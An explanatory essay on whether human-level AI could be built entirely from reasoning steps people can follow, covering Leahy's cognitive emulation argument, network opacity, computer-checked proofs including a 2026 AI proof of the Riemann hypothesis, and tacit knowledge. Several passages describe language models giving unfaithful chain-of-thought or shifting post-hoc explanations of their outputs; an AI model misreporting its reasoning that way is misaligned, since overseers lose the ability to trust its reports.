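# Whether capable AI can be built from human-understandable reasoning steps

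## The argument from science and engineering, and the terms it needs

AI safety researchers disagree about whether people could build an AI as capable as a human entirely out of reasoning steps that humans understand. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Conjecture in 2022 and led it until 2026, argued that they could. He made the case in a June 2023 interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, titled *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*

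Leahy used the computer in front of him as an example, saying that he knew a lot about computers but did not really know how this one worked. To find out, he could ask an engineer at Apple to take him through the processor's blueprint, learn transistor physics from a book, and check the operating system's source code. The machine is the result of what he called an "unbroken chain of human reasoning", in which no step is superhuman. He admitted that following the whole chain would take a massive amount of work, and probably no single person has ever done it. The argument requires only that a person or a book can explain any given step.

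Leahy also argued that the chain has to exist because many thousands of people at Apple, the chipmaker TSMC and the assembler Foxconn had to coordinate to make the machine, and they did so by communicating at a human level. If any stage had depended on a leap that its author could not explain, nobody could have taught it or built on it. He concluded that an AI could reach human-level ability in the same way, using only inferences that people can follow. He called this an existence proof, which shows that something is possible but not how hard it would be to do again, in this case with a machine.

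### Neural networks, forward passes and chains of thought

The argument is needed mainly because engineers do not build AI the way they build processors. Most software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems, consists mainly of adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training sets their values, so nobody chooses them by hand.

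A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In rough outline, its training begins with weights set to random values. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made that token more probable, and moves all the weights a little in the better direction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks approve of, also by adjusting the weights slightly.

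A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The network takes in the text as lists of numbers, combines them with its weights in one layer of arithmetic after another, and outputs probabilities for the next token. In a standard language model, each forward pass produces a single token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so even a short paragraph takes dozens of passes.

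Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that has to multiply 17 by 24 might write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. The written 340 becomes part of the input to every later forward pass, so the model can reuse it much as a person uses a note on paper. A reader can check each of these lines, but can't check the arithmetic inside a forward pass in this way because it leaves no such text.

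People call trained networks opaque for this reason. Anyone with the files can read every weight, but there is no account of what the weights mean. OpenAI explained in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its engineers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, and that the result is a web of connections "no human can easily decipher". In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) compared the situation to genetics, where a laboratory can sequence a patient's entire genome and still not know what most of it does. Leahy first told Greenberg that researchers have "no idea" how these systems work, then softened this to "basically no idea" when Greenberg questioned it. He said he could not give a real answer to why a model had produced a given sentence, or go in and correct the thought that led to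 it.

An understandable step is an inference from stated premises that an informed person can follow, seeing why the premises support the conclusion without having to trust the source. An opaque inference is a step whose result people can use even though nobody can currently explain its grounds in a way a person could follow. Some opaque inferences may turn out to have explanations that researchers have not yet found.

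### Building a system versus explaining one afterwards

Much research on opacity starts from a finished network and tries to work out what it has learned. *Zoom In* (2020), an early statement of this programme, reported that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons (small computing units). These explanations come after the network has acquired its abilities, and some of those abilities may have no explanation short and simple enough for a person to understand.

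Leahy's argument is about building a system from steps whose grounds the builders already know, so that they understand it before it becomes capable or as it does. The risk here is instead that a system understandable by design may turn out too weak to be of much use.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, falls between the two. Transformers are the type of network that most language models use. In an ordinary one, each neuron connects to thousands of others and does several jobs at once. The researchers trained transformers with most of the connection weights forced to zero, which made the internal computations easier to trace. The steps in these networks still came from training rather than from a programmer, but the constraint limited training to simpler candidates. At a given size, sparser networks were easier to interpret but performed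 worse. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable remained a challenge beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a small fraction of the billions in a leading model.

Other branches of engineering rarely face this choice, a difference that Leahy and Gabe Alfour, his co-author at Conjecture, emphasised. They wrote that if somebody built a faster and more manoeuvrable aeroplane than theirs, they would assume that person understood aeroplanes better than they did. In most fields, people tinker with something small, learn how it works, then use that knowledge to build something large and reliable. Builders of bridges and nuclear reactors predict and bound the effects of their work before they build it. AI developers can make a system more capable by adding data and computing power, without understanding it any better. Leahy and Alfour meant this as a complaint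 about current practice, but it also counts against any hope that commercial pressure will favour understandable systems, since a company can evidently build more capable systems without making them understandable.

### The argument in premises

Leahy gave his argument in conversation and did not number its parts. Laid out in order, it has three premises:

1. Science and engineering proceed by steps that others can follow.
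2. Their success shows that human-level ability needs no other kind of step.
3. A machine can produce such chains of steps, and the chain can be what really causes its output.

If all three hold, people can build a human-level AI that makes no inference humans cannot follow.

Leahy based the claim about science mostly on how little information people can pass to one another. A scientist's thoughts have to go through language to reach anyone else, and language carries very little compared with what a brain handles internally. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and they use paper for arithmetic with more than a few digits. He argued that the methods people use to coordinate research must therefore be simple, or they would not work at all. He also said that a massive amount of human cognition takes place outside the brain, in tools and institutions. Greenberg objected that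 scientists often reach their ideas by intuition and supply the explicit grounds only when they defend the result to others. Leahy largely agreed, which is why he spoke about coordination rather than how individuals think.

That concession makes the step from science to ability in general more important to the argument. The chain behind a computer explains why the computer works, but not how engineers thought of each part, and an AI doing the engineer's job has to think of the parts. Someone can therefore accept everything Leahy said about blueprints and textbooks and still doubt that steps people can follow are enough to produce them. Leahy replied that people overrate the intuitive part out of what he called "genius worship", and that most science and engineering happens on paper and between people. He did not quantify the intuitive part, and he said he was not fully confident the approach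 would work.

Leahy illustrated the requirement that the chain be the real cause with another example. A user who cannot program asks GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to write a program, and has no way of knowing whether the code is what they wanted or contains something malicious. If asked, GPT-4 will give a plausible explanation of the code. But if the user deletes a model's explanation of why it did something and asks again, Leahy said, the model will often give a completely different one. He saw no reason to think that either explanation had any causal connection with what the model had done.

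He wanted a causal trace instead, a record of the steps that produced the output. The user could "double-click" on any part of the trace and see which fact or logical step a decision rested on. Researchers use "faithfulness" for how well written reasoning reflects the computation behind an answer. A chain of thought looks like a causal trace, and it works as one when it is faithful. But a readable chain of thought can be unfaithful, since a model could reach its answer inside the forward passes and write plausible steps that played no part in producing it.

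Leahy also stated the main objection to his own argument. He asked Greenberg to imagine a species whose children inherit all their parents' memories. Its members would never need to teach each other anything, and their science could proceed by leaps that make no sense to a human. He expected neural networks to be like this and to learn "crazy, complex, alien leaps of logic" unless somebody builds them to prevent it. The comparison fits rather well, because copying a network's weights passes on everything it has learned, explained or not, and next-token training rewards a correct prediction even if nobody could follow the reasoning behind it.

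How much this weakens the argument depends on why networks learn such leaps. If they do so because nothing in ordinary training discourages it, a different design could avoid the leaps. Leahy's conclusion would then survive as a claim about what is possible, though not about what companies are likely to build. But if some abilities people rely on, such as judging a chess position at a glance, cannot be broken down into steps that anyone could state and follow, then human-level ability needs another kind of step and the second premise is false. Leahy took the first view. In the interview he said he expected networks to learn these leaps by default and expected a different design to avoid them, but he offered no experiments to support either expectation.

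### Cognitive emulation

The argument was meant to support a research programme called cognitive emulation, or CoEm, which Conjecture announced in February 2023. The company deliberately published few technical details because it believed other companies were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. It did not claim to have invented the ideas, and it named several people and organisations with similar ones. The central aim was to build an AI that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A conventional chess program would not qualify, however well it played, if it chose its moves by a method no human player uses.

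Cognitive emulation was meant to reproduce the logic of a person's thought process, on whatever machinery was convenient, so that people could understand the result itself. It differs from older proposals to copy a person's brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, which are appealing because the copy should behave as the person would. Conjecture pointed out that such a copy would still be a black box, and that people would trust it because they trusted the copying.

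Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows how. Most modern machine learning is Magic in this sense, and so is a lot of human intuition. The company proposed to use as little Magic as possible and to keep track of where each piece was and why it was there. Conjecture based this approach on the programming language Rust, which protects programmers from a class of memory errors by default and makes them mark any code that gives up the protection with the keyword "unsafe". In practice this meant building a system from components and using language models sparingly, according to Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, whereas the usual approach puts one large general model at the centre.

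Magic includes intuition, so a faithful emulation of human thought would have to include parts that humans cannot explain. A cognitive emulation would therefore have understandable steps between its components, but some of the components would remain opaque. This is a weaker result than the conclusion of the three premises, although it may be enough for Conjecture's purpose.

That purpose was to limit what a system can do. Leahy first described the goal to Greenberg as systems "as smart as humans and no smarter". Greenberg replied that the chess computer Deep Blue was already superhuman at chess and that ChatGPT had read more than any person ever has. Leahy then dropped the phrase and instead described systems that solve problems the way humans do. Such a system could still outperform people, since it would not need sleep, but it was not supposed to invent anything that the mathematician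 John von Neumann could not have invented. Conjecture's suggested test was that one should be able to replace the humans in any scheme with cognitive emulations without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. The company accepted that this would be a slower path to general AI. It compared this to chess, where Deep Blue took a lot of custom human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself.

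Conjecture described its goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Leahy used "aligned" for a system that reliably does what its user wants even when the user makes a mistake, and he told Clearer Thinking that he did not know how to build one. He said that if a user asked to be shot in the foot, an aligned system would refuse and bring flowers, but a cognitive emulation would take off the whole leg. He also did not think the system's limits would hold if its owner was careless. For example, an owner would break the bounds that made it safe by running it in a loop, so that it kept setting itself new tasks, and telling it to build nanotechnology.

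## What makes a reasoning step understandable to a human

Leahy's argument requires a chain of reasoning in which people can follow every step. If taken literally, that requirement is already met by a trained network. A forward pass consists of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations, and anyone who has finished school can follow each one. If the network had a billion weights, a person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 32 years to produce a single token. They would then have a long list of correct calculations but no idea why the network had produced that token rather than another. A useful definition of "understandable" has to exclude a calculation like this one but include a proof or a circuit diagram.

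### Following a rule without knowing what it is for

*On Computable Numbers*, Alan Turing's 1936 paper, breaks calculation by rule into the simplest steps that a person can follow. Turing imagined a clerk working on squared paper who can take in only a few squares at once and has a limited number of possible states of mind. The symbols the clerk sees and the clerk's current state of mind determine the next step. In one step the clerk changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and perhaps enters a new state of mind. Turing wanted operations "so elementary that it is not easy to imagine them further divided". Mathematicians now call a device that works this way a Turing machine, and they generally accept that it can carry out, however slowly, any calculation that follows a definite rule, including every forward pass of any neural network.

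Turing also considered a clerk who stops after each step and leaves a note on how to continue. A stranger could use the note and the written work so far to do the next step. A thousand strangers could finish the calculation this way without any of them knowing what it was for.

In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception cannot come from mechanism. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but his observation holds without it, because a person can see all the parts and still lack an explanation. In a real mill, somebody could explain to the visitor that the wheel turns the shaft, which turns the stone that grinds the grain. That explanation describes the same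 parts by what they do for the milling.

In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a man who knows no Chinese takes the place of the machine. He sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes against the rules and copies out other shapes, producing replies that read like a native speaker's. Searle argued from this that running a program is not enough for understanding a language. His critics answered that the whole room, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Either way, the man has followed every instruction correctly but cannot tell what the questions were about or whether his answers were sensible.

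### Four conditions

The clerk, the visitor and the man in the room all lack a reason for the result. An understandable step has to supply one, and four conditions make its definition precise enough to test:

1. The step gives a reason in the terms of the subject.
2. An informed person can check it in a reasonable time.
3. People can teach it to others.
4. Its conclusion is what the next step uses.

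A doctor might prescribe penicillin because a throat swab grew streptococcus and penicillin kills streptococcus. People can understand her reason because it refers to the things she is deciding about, the bacteria and the drug. A neural network might recommend the same drug after adding up several billion products, but nobody could tell from reading the arithmetic which part of it represented the bacteria.

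What counts as a reasonable time depends on who is checking and why. A mathematician may spend a year on a theorem, while someone supervising an AI system at work may have a few seconds per decision. "Informed" is also relative. It describes someone trained in the subject, with an ordinary human memory and lifespan. Both terms have borderline cases, but 32 years for one token is clearly too long.

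People must be able to teach the step because someone can feel that they see why something is true without being able to explain it to anyone else. A student who has learned the doctor's reason can apply it to a new case, and will not make the mistake of prescribing penicillin for a sore throat caused by a virus, as someone who had only memorised "sore throat, penicillin" would.

The last condition excludes reasons that did not help produce the system's answer, such as the lines of an unfaithful chain of thought, which may all be correct. People can judge the other conditions from the text alone, but to judge this one they need to know how the system ran.

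A chain of a million steps that each meet the four conditions could still be too long for a reader to keep track of. People deal with this by grouping. An engineer explains a few transistors as a logic gate, a few gates as a circuit that adds, and many such circuits as part of a processor. Each group has its own purpose and its own reason for working. The four conditions apply to groups as well as to single steps, so a long chain is understandable if its steps form groups that meet the conditions, and those groups form larger ones that also meet them, up to the whole chain.

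### Checking a step and understanding it

Mathematics cleanly separates checking from understanding because it has an exact definition of a valid step. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the version that David Hilbert stated about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ, where each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ ("if Aⱼ, then Aᵢ"). For example, if a list already contains "n is divisible by 4" and "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", it may continue with "n is even". A computer can check this step without understanding divisibility, because it only has to confirm that the same strings of symbols appear in the right places.

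A person can check every step of a calculation without learning why the result is true. For example, the first hundred odd numbers, from 1 to 199, add up to 10,000. A clerk can confirm this with 99 additions and still not know why the total is a round number. Someone else might start with a single tile, lay three tiles around two of its sides to make a 2-by-2 square, then add five more to make a 3-by-3 square. Each new border needs two more tiles than the last, because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, and the ninety-ninth border completes a 100-by-100 square. The second person can use this pattern to predict the sum of the first thousand odd numbers at once, while the clerk would have to do more additions.

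In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proof from intelligible proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. For most of history the two went together, since nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, but with AI this is no longer guaranteed. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes mathematics videos, argues that mathematicians have always rewarded proofs as a stand-in for understanding. Because of AI, he thinks they should now give comparable credit for what he calls a "motivated explanation".

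People can understand a reasoning step that is wrong. De Toffoli and Duede recall William Thurston's theorem about the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces, which other mathematicians considered a great insight but criticised for its incomplete proofs. An AI built from understandable steps could also be wrong often, but a person who can follow the steps has a fair chance of finding the mistakes.

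### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers began arguing seriously about checking reasoning without understanding it in the late 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one. They then showed that any map that needs five colours and contains one of these arrangements could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needs five. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five.

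Anyone can learn that strategy in a few minutes. A computer took more than a thousand hours to go through the arrangements, and nobody could have done it by hand. The proof therefore has an understandable outline with one enormous step in the middle, and people accepted that step because they trusted the machine and the program.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by proof. An ordinary proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look over the whole of it and be convinced. The four-colour proof rests partly on a computer run, which Tymoczko regarded as an experiment, so people know the theorem in something like the way they know a result in physics. He imagined a Martian community with a mathematical genius, Simon, whose early proofs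 are brilliant and can be verified by the others. Later Simon announces results that nobody else can check, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability affects whether people can verify that something is a proof, not whether it is one. That seems right about the word "proof", but it doesn't refute Tymoczko's point about people's grounds for belief, and the definition of an understandable step depends on those grounds. A reader who accepts the thousand hours of computing has to trust a source, even if an excellent one.

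That trust has since become easier to justify. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts the four-colour theorem among the results that now have a formal proof, checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. Formalising Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 working years of human labour. Formalisation made both results more certain, but did not make the long lists of cases easier for a person to understand.

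### The Riemann hypothesis, proved and not yet understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at inputs on a single line, apart from a well-known simple series (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

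Alpöge published the 17-million-line proof only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), by the language's chief architect, describes a design with a small trusted kernel, the part of the program that makes the final check. Because the kernel checks every step, nobody has to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. If the proof passed, the theorem would be true even if Claude had been guessing or trying to deceive people.

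Verifying a formal proof takes more than running a checker successfully, as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) shows. A checker cannot detect whether a formal statement differs from what people meant by it, so it matters that experts in number theory had already reviewed the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement and not a similar one. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran similar checks at the University of Waterloo. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled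 and that an independent kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind the result without an error. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had failed.

The Lean proof is as good a guarantee as mathematics has ever had that a theorem is true, but it gives almost no account of why. Experts in the field could not make sense of the broad outline in Alpöge's four-page announcement. One of them told *Transformation*, a weekly Quanta Magazine column, that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

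People understood parts of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, lays out the argument in three stages. First, methods from several areas of number theory give an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. Second, a zero to the right of the critical line would make those sums exceed the bound, so there are no zeros on the right. Third, the zeta function has a symmetry that pairs every zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either. Specialists already knew how arguments like the last two work, and the difficulty is in proving the bound.

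Rubinstein's own guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, stops at much the same place. In 265 pages, it derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of the thirteen outright and relies on the Lean code to establish that the inequality holds. A reader learns what the inequality is and why it would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but has to take the inequality itself on trust.

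The original proof was longer than it needed to be. Alpöge had justified releasing only code by saying that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke. The actual draft had about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge expected most of it to turn out unnecessary. Rubinstein records that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems that had about 76,000 lines and passed every check. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 working years to read the first version and about five weeks to read the second, though the second version's lines are probably denser.

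Five weeks is a reasonable time in research mathematics, but a person could spend it confirming every line, like the clerk adding odd numbers, and still not know why the upper bound holds. The shorter version is short enough to check, but mathematicians still have to find the groups of steps that have their own purpose and reason.

### One person or a community

Alpöge did not fully understand the proof he released. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that releasing it without that understanding was "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari, also a number theorist, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a blog post he wrote as Persiflage (2026). He thought Conrad's view belonged to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and he saw no sense in throwing away a correct proof. He compared Alpöge to someone who had found a book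 in a library and taken it off the shelf, so everyone could now try to read it.

A reader replied to Calegari's post that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and its proof fills many thousands of pages written by about a hundred mathematicians. If something were understandable only when one person understood all of it, the classification would not qualify, nor would Leahy's computer or most of modern science.

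John Hardwig examined this situation in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for every part of it. Each had to rely on colleagues with different training. Hardwig argued that this is rational, because someone who has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a belief also has good reasons to share it. In his view, either individuals can know things without ever having had the evidence for them, or the knowledge belongs to the community as a whole.

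When a chain of reasoning is as long as a computer's, the only workable standard is whether a community can understand it. A step meets that standard if some members of the community can follow it and teach it to the rest. This weakens the definition of an understandable step less than it might seem to. Hardwig's physicists trusted one another, but someone knew the reasons for each part of the experiment, and a colleague with enough time could have learned them. De Toffoli and Duede make the same point about mathematics in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Mathematicians constantly borrow results from outside their own field, but proofs are special because anyone could in principle check them without trusting anyone else.

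The classification of finite simple groups meets that standard reasonably well, because people wrote its parts and others studied them. In late November 2026, the central estimate in the Riemann proof did not. Anyone who asked why it held would have gone from the guide to the Lean code and then to the kernel, without finding a person who could explain it. Under Hardwig's principle, mathematicians still have excellent grounds for believing the theorem, much as the Martians did for believing Simon.

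Communities also need time to understand reasoning, and their attention is limited. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, and call the release "industrial pollution". They fear that human attention will run out long before the manuscripts do. Their complaint is harsh, given that the results are correct, but it identifies a real limit. Even if people could follow each step in a body of work in a reasonable time, the whole could grow faster than they can follow it. Supervisors would have the same problem with an AI that reasons much faster than they do.

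Proof checkers can also help people understand a proof. When Peter Scholze had doubts about one of his own proofs, a team under Johan Commelin translated it into Lean. According to the project behind the language, Lean (2026), the team used the software as a guide to verify and simplify the argument without fully understanding it. Scholze described Lean as an assistant for getting through a "thick jungle". Because the checker confirms each small step, people can safely simplify an argument before they understand it, and the simpler version is easier to understand.

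### Unexplained and unexplainable

Humans may still come to understand the Riemann proof, and another AI proof shows how quickly that can happen. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that confines the zeros to a band around the line. Human experts had unpacked it less than two weeks later, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

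The full proof will probably take longer to understand. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years, and that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the last 50 years of number theory in it. Few people know all of that material, which is a reason to expect slow progress but not failure. Mathematicians also usually find other proofs of a theorem after the first, and McBurnett quotes Terence Tao on the value of a result being "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

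Calling an inference unexplainable is a much stronger claim than saying nobody has explained it yet. It means that no explanation exists that a person could follow in a reasonable time. Failing to find an explanation is weak evidence for this, because someone might find one later. Researchers have worked out how some small trained neural networks do their calculations, even though nothing in the training made those methods readable.

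Logic does show that some theorems have only proofs too long for any person to ever read. Suppose a formula took the length of any provable statement and gave an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then settle whether a statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. But Turing proved in the same 1936 paper that no mechanical procedure can settle this for every statement, so no such formula exists. For example, some provable statements of n symbols have only proofs longer than 2 to the power of 2ⁿ symbols.

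The result rules out the assumption that people could find a human-readable explanation for every truth if they looked hard enough. But it does not identify any theorem that anyone wanted to prove, and extra axioms can make some long proofs short. It also concerns formal proof, so it does not show whether diagnosing an illness or writing a good program requires steps of this kind.

Chess offers a more concrete candidate for a reasoning step that people can't understand. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and in some of these positions the quickest forced win takes more than 500 moves. Any player can confirm that each move is legal, and a computer can confirm that it is the best one available. Yet strong players who study these sequences see no plan in long stretches of them. There may be a plan that nobody has noticed, or the only reason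 each move works may be the whole tree of replies that could follow it, which is far too large for anyone to hold in mind.

### Five cases

Different kinds of reasoning differ in which conditions they meet. The entry for a machine-checked proof describes the central estimate of the Riemann proof as it stood in late November 2026.

| Case | Reason in the subject's terms | Checkable in a reasonable time | Teachable | Next step uses the conclusion |
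|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine-checked proof | Not yet found | By computer | Not yet | Yes |
| A network's arithmetic | No | One operation, yes; a forward pass, no | The arithmetic, yes; its purpose, no | Yes |
| A doctor's hunch | Not stated | Only against the outcome | Partly, through long practice | Yes |
| Unusual chess move by a machine | Sometimes, after analysis | If the winning line is short | Once players find the idea | Yes for the move; uncertain for the explanation |

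Leahy requires reasoning steps that both produce the answer and give reasons for it. The network's arithmetic meets only the first condition, and a chain of thought that played no part in the answer meets only the second. Research that deals with only one of these failures addresses only part of the problem.

A doctor who says that a patient "looks wrong" and orders tests for a blood infection may be using tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. The hunch is not an understandable step, but it can be a premise in one if somebody has recorded how often the doctor's hunches were right. If tests have confirmed an infection in eight out of ten such cases, a colleague has a clear reason to order them, even though neither can say what the doctor noticed. A mathematician who writes "the Riemann hypothesis is true, therefore" is in the same position. Understandable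 reasoning can therefore contain opaque results, as Conjecture intended when it proposed to keep track of its Magic, but people need independent evidence for each of them.

A good reason for a chess move may not be the reason a machine played it. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching the tree of possible moves far deeper than any human could. After a surprising move, grandmasters may study the position and find that the move gives up a pawn to trap the enemy bishop. They can check this explanation, teach it and use it in their own games, so the move has become understandable as chess. But Deep Blue may have chosen the move because one number at the end of its search was slightly larger than another. The grandmasters would then have explained why the move was good, but not why Deep Blue played it.

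## Whether science and engineering consist of steps that others can follow

Leahy's first premise is harder to assess than it looks, because scientists sometimes explain their own discoveries in ways that have nothing to do with how they made them, just as grandmasters may when they explain one of Deep Blue's moves. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that there is "no step where a magic black box outputs a magic artifact" in making a computer. But blueprints and textbooks show only what engineers told one another, which may leave out much of what they knew.

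### The coordination argument

Leahy justified the premise by arguing that people have to coordinate through language, which is too narrow a channel for anything very complicated. He described making a computer as a huge network of causes in which people think and then pass something on to others. He called the intuitive thinking inside each person "horrifically complicated" and guessed that reproducing it cleanly would take about 50 years of research. In his view, it consists of a vast number of tiny rules of thumb that work on many quantities at once.

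He also used this picture to answer Greenberg's objection that scientists find ideas by intuition and make them explicit only when defending them. Some parts of the network could use intuition, he argued, as long as what passed between the parts stayed simple. His own design included neural networks for the intuitive parts, and he thought language models already captured most of what was needed there.

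Language limits how complicated a message can be, but this does not guarantee even the reply's narrower claim, that people can follow whatever passes between researchers. A simple message need not contain a reason. A cook, for example, can pass on a recipe in a few simple words although nobody knows why it works. People can also learn from one another without language, by working side by side.

### Finding an idea and defending it

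Philosophers of science have long separated the two activities that Greenberg contrasted. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, credits Hans Reichenbach with coining the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in 1938 to distinguish how scientists actually develop a theory from a rational reconstruction of it. Reichenbach's example was a mathematician who finds a theorem one way and presents it to the public another way.

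Earlier thinkers did not separate discovery from justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton both offered methods that were supposed to produce new knowledge and justify it at the same time. Bacon's investigator would collect observations in tables, evaluate them, and refine the results by experiment to reach secure conclusions. If science worked like that, the steps that led to a discovery would also justify it, and Leahy's premise would be true in its strongest form.

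By 1840 William Whewell had divided discovery into having a "happy thought", using it to bind known facts together, and testing the result. He believed that no rule could produce the happy thought, though only a prepared mind would have it. Many twentieth-century philosophers went further and treated how people get ideas as a question for psychology, not logic. Leahy could accept that view without much damage to the argument, because ideas could come from anywhere as long as people then justified them by steps that others could follow.

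The boundary between discovery and justification is less clear than this suggests. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that scientists have reasons for thinking a hypothesis worth trying before they have reasons to accept it. If he was right, people can follow part of the process of discovery too, which supports Leahy's position. Thomas Kuhn argued in the 1970s that scientists choosing between rival theories weigh accuracy, scope and simplicity without any shared rule for doing so. This weakens Leahy's position, because it means that justification also involves unexplained judgement. Schickore reports in *Genres of justification* that philosophers still disagree about whether the distinction is indispensable, irrelevant or harmful, and that historically minded philosophers have opposed it most strongly.

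Even a clear justification can misreport how a scientist arrived at an idea. The biologist Peter Medawar asked in 1963 whether the scientific paper was a fraud, because papers describe an orderly progression from data to conclusion when the scientist really began with a guess and then tested it. Although a paper is therefore a poor record of how its author reached the idea, it can still cause what other people do next, since they rely on the published grounds when they repeat the experiment or design a component. This is enough for Leahy's claim about coordination, but not for an AI that both finds ideas and defends them, because its supervisors could not learn from a defence written like a scientific paper why it had chosen that idea.

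### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that all of science involves unexplained judgement. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966), he denied that explicit inference could achieve scientific discovery, and held that people rely on many clues that they do not attend to and often cannot name. Medical students, for example, struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teachers can show them examples, but the students have to discover what to look for themselves, and afterwards they cannot put it into words either.

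Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns by memorising the formula for keeping balance. A cyclist who starts to tip must steer towards the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius r depends on the speed v and the angle of imbalance a. Polanyi gave the relation as r ∝ v²/a. With gravity included and a small angle in radians, this becomes r ≈ v²/(ga), where g is about 9.8 m/s². At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres, and doubling the speed makes it four times as large.

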